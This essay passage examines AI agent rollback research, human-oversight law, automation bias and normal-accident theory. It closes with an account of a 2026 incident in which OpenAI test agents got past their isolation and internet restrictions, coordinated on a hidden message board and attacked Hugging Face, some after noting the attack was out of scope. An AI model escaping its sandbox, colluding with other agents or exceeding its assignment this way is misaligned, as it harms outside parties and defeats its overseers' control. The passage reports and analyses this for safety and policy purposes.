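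If the flight is non-refundable, the software should book it only after confirming the hotel and the car. A compensating action can also fail, for example because the hotel's website is down, so the software has to keep trying or ask a person for help.

#### When the reply goes missing

Recovery is harder if the car company accepts the booking but its confirmation never arrives, because the software cannot detect whether the booking failed. Trying again may leave the customer with two cars, while cancelling the rest of the trip may leave them with a car and no flight.

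In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents recover when a reply goes missing after they have changed something. They ran each task twice under the same settings, once normally and once with the missing reply. Two small open-weight models completed 83.5 per cent of the normal runs, but recovered from the missing reply in only 46.7 per cent of the cases they had completed normally. When agents simply tried again, 53 per cent of trials produced a duplicate, such as a second charge. Later tests with commercial models showed the same gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault.

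The usual way to stop a retried request from being carried out twice is to give each request a unique label, so that the receiving service can recognise a repeat and ignore it. On the three tasks where the service checked these labels, agents always recovered and never produced a duplicate. On five tasks where the service didn't protect against repeats, retrying produced a duplicate every time. Whether an agent can recover may therefore depend more on the services it uses than on how capable it is.

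### Rollback for AI agents

Few researchers have built ways for AI agents to reverse their actions. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, and found that 269 dealt with retrieving stored information while only 27 offered any form of rollback. The 27 included systems that restore an agent's own records and others that compensate for a half-finished task. Ding and colleagues judged that reversing effects outside the agent, such as a payment, was even rarer. The gap between work on retrieval and work on rollback is large, although the collection is incomplete and some of the works had no need for rollback.

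Three recent systems restore different things. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses agents to repair faulty cloud services. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets agents return to an earlier point in a long engineering task. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) restores an earlier state while keeping what the agent has learned since. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier, which grades how reversible an action is, can require confirmation that someone has saved a copy before the agent acts, but it doesn't save anything itself.

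| System | What it saves | What it cannot restore |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The cloud resources each command changes, in order | Some application data and effects on outside services |
| Zhuang and colleagues | The agent's working context and the files in its workspace | Network requests and calls to outside services |
| Yu and colleagues | The test environment and the agent's recent history, plus separate notes | Effects beyond the test environment |
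| Waghmare and Sufi | Nothing; other software has to make the copy | Information that outsiders have already received |

#### Repairing a cloud service

STRATUS gives a faulty service a severity score based on its alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. It then attempts a repair of up to 20 commands. If the score is higher afterwards, STRATUS reverses the changes, starting with the latest. It also blocks commands that it cannot undo or replaces them with safer ones, for example by moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it.

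Chen and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o on 13 repair problems. It solved nine, compared with six for the best of the other agents. It solved only two when allowed a single attempt, and three when it could try again without undoing its failed repairs. Most of the benefit therefore came from starting each attempt in a clean state. On 18 problems from another benchmark it solved half, but in eight of those problems it relied on restarting a component, which removed the artificial fault. A restart would not fix a lasting problem, such as a broken disk.

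Chen and colleagues prove that the service will be no worse after a repair than before it, assuming that the undo restores the earlier state exactly. This guarantee does not cover what happens during the repair. In one of their examples, a failed repair raises the severity from 15 to 30 before the system reverses it, and customers could notice the disruption in the meantime.

#### Returning to an earlier point in a task

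AgentRewind saves a checkpoint each time the agent makes a decision. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint and write itself a note about what went wrong. The software then restores the files and the agent's context to that checkpoint and adds the note.

In one test, an agent had to repair a software library and catalogue files, including six that were deliberately malformed and had to stay that way. It ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid ones. AgentRewind let the agent return to the point just before that command, recovering the original files and keeping its earlier repairs. An agent without rollback recreated malformed files, but they did not match the originals. Another restarted from the beginning each time, which restored the files but lost the repairs.

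Across 82 engineering tasks, AgentRewind raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2 to 87.8 per cent. On another benchmark, the rate rose from 78.7 to 83.1 per cent. Zhuang and colleagues also continued each of 50 failed runs in two ways. Agents completed 30 per cent of these runs when they could rewind and 8 per cent when they could only carry on.

Incomplete rollback was worse than no rollback. When the researchers restored the agent's context but not its files, the success rate fell to 43.9 per cent, compared with 62.2 per cent for agents without rollback. The agent no longer remembered changes that were still in its files. It could also forget effects outside the workspace. An agent restored to a point before it sent an email may send it again unless its notes mention the first one.

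AgentRewind also relied on feedback from the benchmark to show the agent which requirement its work had failed. Outside a test, someone has to notice the mistake before anyone can undo it.

#### Keeping the lessons

In a system designed by Yu and colleagues, an agent can request a rollback, but a separate reviewer decides whether one is needed. The reviewer is another call to the same language model, and it also checks the agent's progress at intervals. After a rollback, the agent keeps notes on its goal, the environment, its earlier attempts and why the last one failed. The notes leave out its current position and possessions because the rollback has changed them.

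The researchers tested this on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and questions that require tools. Depending on the model, average success was 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points higher than with the best alternative method. In the science experiments, one model succeeded 76.8 per cent of the time with the full system, 70.5 per cent with notes but no rollback, and 69.4 per cent with rollback but no notes, when it could easily repeat a mistake it did not remember.

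All of these results come from tests. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, found that the evidence on making agent applications reliable came mainly from software repositories and test systems. It found only one study of agent applications in real use.

### Whether an undo button justifies more autonomy

If people can easily reverse an agent's mistakes, asking them to approve every step wastes their time. Waghmare and Sufi suggest letting an agent make a change that can be undone exactly and tell someone afterwards, but requiring it to ask before doing anything harder to reverse.

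They estimated the effect of such a policy by replaying 2,158 recorded agent runs, some of which included malicious instructions planted by the benchmark's designers. In 1,209 ordinary runs, their software would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or 1,903 times if agents could add to a file without asking when there was a saved copy. In the runs with planted instructions, the policy cut requests from 765 to 751. The simulated copies restored every file exactly, but the policy saved people very little work, and 14 of the 15 requests it removed were in runs where someone was trying to manipulate the agent. These results come from one group of recordings, and agents that mostly edit files could benefit much more.

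An undo command may also fail to reverse an action fully. When Waghmare and Sufi reversed a saved change in Git during an unfinished merge, Git restored the files but not the record of the merge. They conclude that an undo command alone does not justify autonomy, and that someone also has to verify that the recovery works.

The opposite policy, blocking every action that lacks a good way to reverse it, has drawbacks too. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested software that looks for a way to reverse an agent's action before allowing it. They used six models on airline, retail and telecom customer service tasks. Average task scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and industry, and the strongest model's score on airline tasks fell from 0.66 to 0.54. Customers often want something final, such as a purchase, and an agent that refuses to do it is less useful.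 The scores do not measure how much harm the software prevented.

In IT Brew, Avinash Rajeev of PwC suggests letting an agent coordinate the work while a fixed script makes critical changes, such as disabling accounts. Before making a change, the script would write an "undo file" describing how to reverse it. Because the script does the same thing every time, engineers can test the reversal before they rely on it.

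#### Taking greater risks

An undo button may encourage people to take more risks. Chen and colleagues consider this an advantage, because an agent that can reverse a failed repair can attempt more ambitious ones. Their view is reasonable if the undo can reverse any damage the agent might do.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a month and makes one serious mistake in every 1,000, or ten a month. A new undo system repairs nine of them, which leaves one. Reassured, the company drops most of its approvals and lets the agent take 200,000 actions a month. The agent now makes 200 serious mistakes a month, and the undo system leaves 20 unrepaired, twice as many as before the system was introduced. The company might still accept this, since it gets 20 times as much work done.

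The result could be worse if the extra actions are harder to reverse. An undo system that repairs nine in ten mistakes in a company's own files may repair very few once the agent also sends emails and makes payments. The rollback experiments measured how often agents finished their tasks, so they do not show whether companies would respond in this way.

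## Human approval and oversight required by rule

Once an agent has emailed a patient's records to a stranger, the disclosure cannot be undone, so the last safeguard is a person who checks the message before it is sent. Lawmakers and military officials require human checks for some automated decisions. Their rules mostly specify who must be able to intervene, but experiments suggest that people intervene less often than they should.

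### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that scores loan or job applicants. (Software that checks payments for fraud is not covered, because the Act exempts fraud detection from its rule on credit scoring.) The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the duty of human oversight. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. The overseers must be able to do five things, paraphrased below with a loan officer as the example.

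| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies | Notice that self-employed applicants have suddenly started to score badly |
| 14(4)(b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | Remember that the next score may be wrong even if the last 500 looked right |
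| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score estimates the risk of default |
| 14(4)(d) | Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all | Grant a loan despite a low score |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Suspend scoring while applications wait |

These clauses describe what the human overseer must be able to do. The provider has to make it possible for the loan officer to reject a bad score, but Article 14 never requires the officer to reject one.

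The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, chooses the overseers. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must pick people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them support. Together, the two articles touch on every condition for a usable override except time. A lawyer could argue that nobody can "effectively" oversee 3,000 scores a day, but the Act sets no numerical limit.

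Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. Those authorities are among the most likely users of such systems, so the exemption could remove much of the rule's effect.

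These duties don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The law firm Cooley explains that the technical standards companies needed to demonstrate compliance were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Cooley also lists 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. A model lawfully on sale before its deadline can generally stay on sale without meeting the new duties, as long as its design doesn't change materially. Some of the systems people use in 2028 may therefore never have to satisfy Article 14.

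### Article 22 of the data protection regulation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, an organisation may still automate such a decision if the person expressly consents, a contract makes it necessary, or the law authorises it. The organisation must then provide safeguards, which may include the right to obtain human intervention. That intervention often comes only after the system has made its decision, such as refusing a loan.

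A lender could try to exploit the word "solely" by having an employee click on every refusal the computer generates, then claiming that a person had decided. European data protection authorities rejected this in guidelines they endorsed in 2018. Under the guidelines, a token gesture isn't enough, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The United Kingdom has replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes, and the test there is whether there was "meaningful human involvement".

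### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch functions on and off. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop the attack or request more human input.

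The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before fielding. It exempts some weapons that a person supervises, such as defences that shoot down incoming missiles when there are too many for people to handle. It does not cover cyber weapons.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the directive allows weapons that choose their own targets and does not require manual control, contrary to many news reports. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon, without approving each target. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. The US government has defended the word "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgment differs between weapons and situations.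 Human Rights Watch (2023) called the latest revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity. Both descriptions are accurate, and the flexibility makes it hard to say what would break the rule.

President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early October. A Senate committee has approved a draft law that describes in more detail what human judgment involves. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or terminate its attack, and take manual control if it failed. The Pentagon would also have to record failures and near misses. The House version is much less specific, so the Senate draft may not survive.

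### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have asked since about 2013 for "meaningful human control", a phrase that appeals to almost everyone partly because it is vague. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define it by setting two conditions.

- **Tracking:** the system, including the people in it, must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. If a child walks up to a military target and that is a reason not to fire, the system should hold fire.
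- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must appreciate that others can rightly hold them responsible. It must be possible to trace the outcome back to that person's understanding.

Neither condition requires someone to press a button each time. An airbag could satisfy both, because it responds to a crash as its designers intended, and they understood what it would do.

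An operator might approve every alert in two seconds. One test of tracking is to change the facts behind an alert so that the operator should reject it. If the operator still approves it, the operator adds nothing to the system's responsiveness, and only the software can prevent the mistake. Tracing the outcome to the operator also fails if the operator doesn't know what the alerts are based on or how often they are wrong. The outcome may still trace back to someone else, such as a manager who knew the error rate and set a target of 1,800 approvals an hour. That manager understood the system well enough for tracing, although the log would show only the operator's name.

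Approving alerts quickly doesn't by itself prove that the operator is failing. An expert can recognise some things in two seconds, and an operator should approve every alert if every alert is right. To test the operator, someone has to slip in alerts known to be wrong and count how many the operator rejects. Airport security services do something similar when they insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage.

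Some cases remain difficult under both conditions. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. A New York Times investigation reported that people had steered the drone towards the station and that its software had then selected a specific target, probably propane tanks. The harm is easy to trace to whoever sent an explosive to a petrol station, but it is much less clear whether anything on board could have responded to the presence of civilians. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't say how much responsiveness is enough, so their account is better for identifying empty approval than for confirming that approval was meaningful.

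### Whether approval catches errors

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested automation bias in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation, some of them with an automated aid that prompted them to act. The gauges were always right, but the aid sometimes wasn't. When the aid missed an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without one. When it prompted a wrong action, they followed it in about 65 per cent of cases, although the gauges contradicted it.

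The second result matters more for approval rules, because an approver's job is to reject bad recommendations. The participants were students doing a simplified task, and trained professionals might do better. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

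| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, which supports the AI Act's requirement that overseers be competent. But even the most experienced group answered wrongly more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The two columns are based on different mammograms, so harder images could account for some of the gap between them.

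Programmers who use AI agents get approval requests far more often than radiologists do, because many agents pause for permission before editing a file or running a command. Some organisations also require approval. Since 8 September 2026, the Pentagon has required human review and approval of AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions in its software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

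Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission requests. The company took this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as the number of requests grows. The figure is consistent with fatigue but doesn't establish it, because judging whether users were careful requires knowing which requests were harmful. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten are harmful, a user who approves 930 may have refused all ten, or may have refused 70 harmless requests and approved all ten harmful ones.

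Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have shifted from approving actions beforehand to stopping the agent while it works, which suits actions they can reverse but is much riskier for those they cannot. The study did not measure how many interruptions prevented harm.

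### The Therac-25

Between 1985 and 1987, a computer-controlled radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave six cancer patients massive overdoses, three of them fatal. Its operators had to confirm treatments at a keyboard. In Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, the founding head of the U.S. Digital Service, writes that the machine often halted with a poorly explained error message and let the operator press P to proceed. The messages rarely meant anything serious, so operators learned to press the key.

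Dickerson writes that operators restarted the Therac-25 dozens or hundreds of times a day. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) reports fewer interruptions, about 40 low-dose faults on some days at one clinic, but that is still enough to make a warning routine. In an accident at Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped and displayed a message that it had delivered no dose, and the operator pressed P to proceed. This happened four more times before the machine refused to continue. The patient received a severe overdose.

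Habit explains only part of this. Because the display was wrong, even an operator who stopped to think would have had reason to believe that the patient needed the treatment. Elish points out that operators could learn of the malfunction only from patients who said they felt pain. More attentive staff might have called an engineer sooner, but they would still have been using the key to confirm something they could not check.

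Leveson and Turner found that the Therac-20, an earlier model, contained one of the same software errors as the Therac-25. The error caused no overdoses on the Therac-20 because independent hardware stopped the beam. Such hardware, unlike a human operator, does not become used to false alarms. The makers of the Therac-25 had removed much of this protection and relied on software instead.

### Moral crumple zones

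The Therac-25's operators largely escaped blame. Elish uses the case to show the limits of her "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest person is blamed for the failure of a system they barely controlled. The overdoses came to light slowly, and by the time newspapers covered them, months of inquiries had placed the fault with the manufacturer. She expects crumple zones to form mostly in the days after a highly visible accident, when it is easy to identify an operator but still hard to identify the causes.

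The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, fits that description better. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. When the stall became extreme, the stall warning stopped because the computer rejected the readings, and it sounded again whenever a pilot correctly began to lower the nose. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. They gave less prominence to the fact that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had started to replace the sensors.

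Rules can help to create a crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for an automated system's failure. US aviation law makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. Elish adds that regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, and only the pilot is considered to have failed. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which lists what overseers must be able to do, could have a similar effect, because a company that has documented its stop button and training course can blame the employee who didn't press the button.

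Operators are sometimes at fault as well. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking down. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not to blame. Elish notes that the car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that Uber's system had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking. Investigators later found that the driver had been watching a programme on her phone, but they also criticised Uber for doing too little about complacency among its drivers. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had neglected her duties, but people reliably do badly at the kind of monitoring Uber had assigned her.

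### Oversight as a justification

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks such rules can do harm even before an accident. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they generally assumed people could oversee the algorithms, although the evidence suggested that people mostly could not. The policies therefore gave false reassurance and helped to legitimise the algorithms. An agency could adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm, for instance to help decide who stays in jail before trial, and answer its critics by pointing to the official who had the final say. Without that answer, the agency might have had to fix or abandon the system.

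Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency, before it uses an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public and its representatives could then reject the plan. This would be slow, and it would be unfair to hold algorithms to a standard that unaided officials could not meet either. But it would catch the case that Article 14 handles worst, in which a company provides every required control but nobody has checked whether people use them well.

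### When human review works

Some reviewers do catch errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, examines a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software gave each report a risk score. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They could do this partly because they had information beyond the score, such as what the caller had told them. A clerk who sees only what the software has gathered would not have that information. The study covered one agency, and its staff did not catch every error.

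Training has a more limited effect. In a separate experiment that Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Bonnie Rosenblatt published in 2000, people who had learned about automation bias followed fewer wrong recommendations but missed just as many events that the machine did not flag. Pairs of people made as many of these errors as individuals did. That is discouraging for the EU's two-person rule, although the rule requires each person to check separately, and these pairs worked together.

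Reviewers also do better with fewer alerts. Marilyn Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals whose computers warned doctors about dangerous combinations of drugs. One ranked its warnings by severity and interrupted doctors less for minor ones, while the other showed them all the same way. Doctors heeded 29 per cent of moderately severe warnings at the first hospital and 10 per cent at the second. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, and heeding a warning is not always the right decision.

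Reviewing only selected cases also saves time. A loan officer who spends two minutes on each of 3,000 scores needs 100 hours, whereas checking the 150 most doubtful takes five. However, nobody sees any mistakes among the other 2,850. Anthropic replaced some of its permission requests with a model that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. The model missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions.

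Reviewers need the power to refuse, and to keep refusing under pressure to resume work. Singh (2026) argues in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that a company's safety team should be able to withhold approval to restart a system until there is enough evidence that its safeguards work. Singh adds that hiring more reviewers achieves little if each sees only one task and nobody assesses the whole.

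Regulators could verify most of this cheaply with a checklist, but that would reveal little about whether reviewers notice mistakes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares checklists with experiments on how well people oversee a system, which are more informative but expensive and specific to one setting. Planting known errors among real cases, as airports do, would be a cheaper compromise for many employers. It would also give the loan officer who approves everything some warning before a real mistake gets through.

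## Whether accidents with AI agents fit these concepts

Perrow, Bainbridge and researchers who studied automation surprise wrote about machines whose behavior designers had specified. An AI agent works out its own steps, so ideas developed for reactors and cockpits may not explain its accidents. Scholars began applying Perrow's theory to AI before agents came into wide use, and a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a hard case for the theory.

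### Perrow's theory applied to AI

Matthijs Maas's *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018) was an early attempt to apply the idea of normal accidents to AI. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) cites it to support the concern that companies hurrying to release AI before their competitors will neglect testing.

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, treat an accident as normal if the operators could not understand the events that led to it. They expect more such accidents as AI takes on broader roles, because it makes systems harder to understand. One of their examples comes from the 1970s and 1980s, when engineers began to use controllers that continually re-estimated how a plant behaved. During a long quiet period, the controller received too little information and its estimates drifted,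 until the plant suddenly began to oscillate. The oscillations gave the controller new information, so it corrected its estimates and the plant settled. No part had failed, and an operator who had never seen this behaviour would not have understood what was happening.

Williams and Yampolskiy also found malicious intent in only eight of the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures. Most of the others were presumably accidents, but not necessarily system accidents, since many could each have resulted from a single faulty component.

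Bianchi and his co-authors would have put AI in 2023 near Perrow's universities, complex but loosely coupled.

 

At the time, few systems fed one model's output into another. Bianchi and colleagues expected coupling to grow as companies connected language models to cars, credit cards and household devices. They suggested loosening it with a confirmation screen where a person had to approve an operation before it went ahead. They also thought AI posed two problems that a reactor does not: almost anyone can obtain it, and its accuracy is limited even when nothing is broken.

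They define coupling as the degree to which parts depend on and affect one another. Perrow's definition is narrower because it also requires tightly coupled parts to lack slack. Under his definition, two systems that constantly exchange data are still loosely coupled if either can wait for the other.

### What has happened to coupling since

Connections between AI and other systems have multiplied. *Normal accidents, artificial life, and meaningful human control* dates the increase to OpenAI's support for plug-ins, which let a chatbot use outside services. Agents now run commands, edit databases and pass work to one another. *EAIR* (2026) looks for failures at the boundaries between agents and credits normal accident theory with anticipating some of them. The research it reviews describes agents that conform to one another, defer to apparent authority and distort information as they pass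 it on. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) argues that some risks arise only when language models interact, even if each one is reliable alone.

These are mostly forms of interactive complexity. Even the "strong coupling" in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) refers to agents being too close and too similar, which helps errors spread. That resembles a shared design fault more than a lack of slack.

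The amount of slack depends on the task. An agent that drafts a report can wait overnight for someone to read it, whereas the agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so in nine seconds. Bianchi and colleagues were therefore right about connections, but how tightly coupled an agent is depends largely on the permissions a company gives it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says that every organisation whose agents have credentials, tools and network access is setting up "its own small chemical plant". The comparison is fair in that a mistake may harm strangers, but people can usually pause an agent more easily than a chemical reaction.

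### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. Many of them got past these restrictions, communicated through an improvised message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data.

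Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available.

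The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from a critical account, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues' *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (2026).

| Date | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the board; they advised that the tests need not stop |
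| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI found that agents had compromised an internal service, made partial repairs and resumed testing |
| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to the agents, and it connected them to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role |
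| 29 July | OpenAI found a last copy of the research model still running |

More than six weeks passed between the first observation and the break-in. Detection time was therefore short compared with the recovery window, but nobody completed the diagnosis or decided to stop the tests.

### The case for a normal accident

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988. A graduate student wanted to measure the size of the early internet, but an error in his program made it spread out of control to about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. The shock led to the creation of an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University. The essay argues that accidents in complex systems are inevitable, and that when people can reconstruct an accident's causes, they can use it to prepare for deliberate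 attacks.

The way the causes combined is a better argument than the comparison with the worm. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the exercises discussed on the message board. Training had made the agents persistent and had taught them, in other settings, to cooperate. A service that many of them used connected tests that were supposed to be separate. When OpenAI rebuilt this service in July, it also happened to erase the board. Each of these facts looks manageable alone, but the combination led agents in separate tests to work together.

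Singh points out that different staff also saw different problems. A researcher might see odd behaviour in one test, while a security team noticed suspicious use of credentials and an engineer dealt with a service that kept failing. This resembles the control room at Three Mile Island, where the crew had many readings but no coherent picture of what was happening.

The essay is less convincing about learning. It says that the truth emerged weeks later at a conference, but OpenAI had disclosed its role five days after Hugging Face reported the intrusion. The history it recounts also shows how slowly institutions learn. The response team started with four part-time workers, and much of the world still had no equivalent when the Melissa virus spread in 1999. Perrow wanted society to redesign or abandon systems prone to such accidents. The essay argues that society may prefer to accept an accident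 if redesign would cost more, but Hugging Face had no say in that choice.

Inevitability would not excuse OpenAI either. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues that the law should treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity if nobody can remove the risk completely. Under American law, people who carry out such activities, for example blasting with explosives, generally have to pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful.

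### The case for negligence

Nguyen and colleagues describe the incident as a 64-day series of failures by identifiable people. Staff continued the tests after seeing forbidden activity, and resumed them two days after finding a serious compromise. OpenAI had deliberately loosened its rules for some of this work. Nguyen and colleagues object to the word "rogue" because it leads investigators to focus on the model instead of the managers who set its goals and limits. In WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), the social scientist Hannes Cools makes the same point: "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards."

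This reverses Elish's moral crumple zone, because here the technology would absorb blame that belongs to people.

OpenAI already had software that monitored agents' written reasoning but did not use it on these tests, so the charge does not depend on unusual foresight. The engineer Vivek Haldar argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* that ordinary monitoring of network traffic should have raised an alarm, and that basic engineering failures explain more than the agents' motives do. Singh sees a parallel between the decisions to continue and those made before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, when people gradually accepted technical problems because earlier ones had seemed manageable.

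Nguyen and colleagues' timeline makes the decision of 27 June look worse than the evidence supports. It mentions the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages at that point, but Wijk and colleagues counted them after testing resumed in July. According to OpenAI, the people who led the July response also did not know about the message board. That may excuse them, but it does not excuse OpenAI, whose staff had seen the board twice and had not told them.

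### The case for a failure of goals

Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment, then did it anyway. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly joined it. Others refused, and a few tried to stop private data from being copied. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code until another posted "GO", which the first treated as permission.

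OpenAI traces this behaviour partly to a training run that contributed to the research model. Complex forms of cheating became more common during that run, and the training then rewarded them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first regarded the break-in mainly as a security problem and later concluded that the models had used "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the break-in a major warning shot.

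In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos offers the simpler explanation that models pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless they are trained not to. This does not fit every agent, since Wijk and colleagues found some that risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the group.

Perrow's theory is of little help with agents that look for ways around a barrier, because valves and pumps do not do this. If 10,000 agents search independently, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a weakness in the barrier, the chance that at least one finds it is about 63 per cent. If that agent tells the others, they can all use it. Designers who treat such a breach as a rare random failure will badly underestimate the risk.

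The instructions and controls around the agents also mattered. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that those used in ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. So poor goals and negligence can both be part of the explanation, especially since people at OpenAI chose both the training and the safeguards.

### Applying Perrow's criterion

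The Hugging Face incident meets part of Perrow's definition of a system accident. Several failures interacted, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI expected separate tests to become a joint attack on another company. But staff had more than six weeks to investigate. The warnings also came from inside OpenAI while the tests were still going on, whereas the engineers who had recognised the danger at Three Mile Island worked for other organisations.

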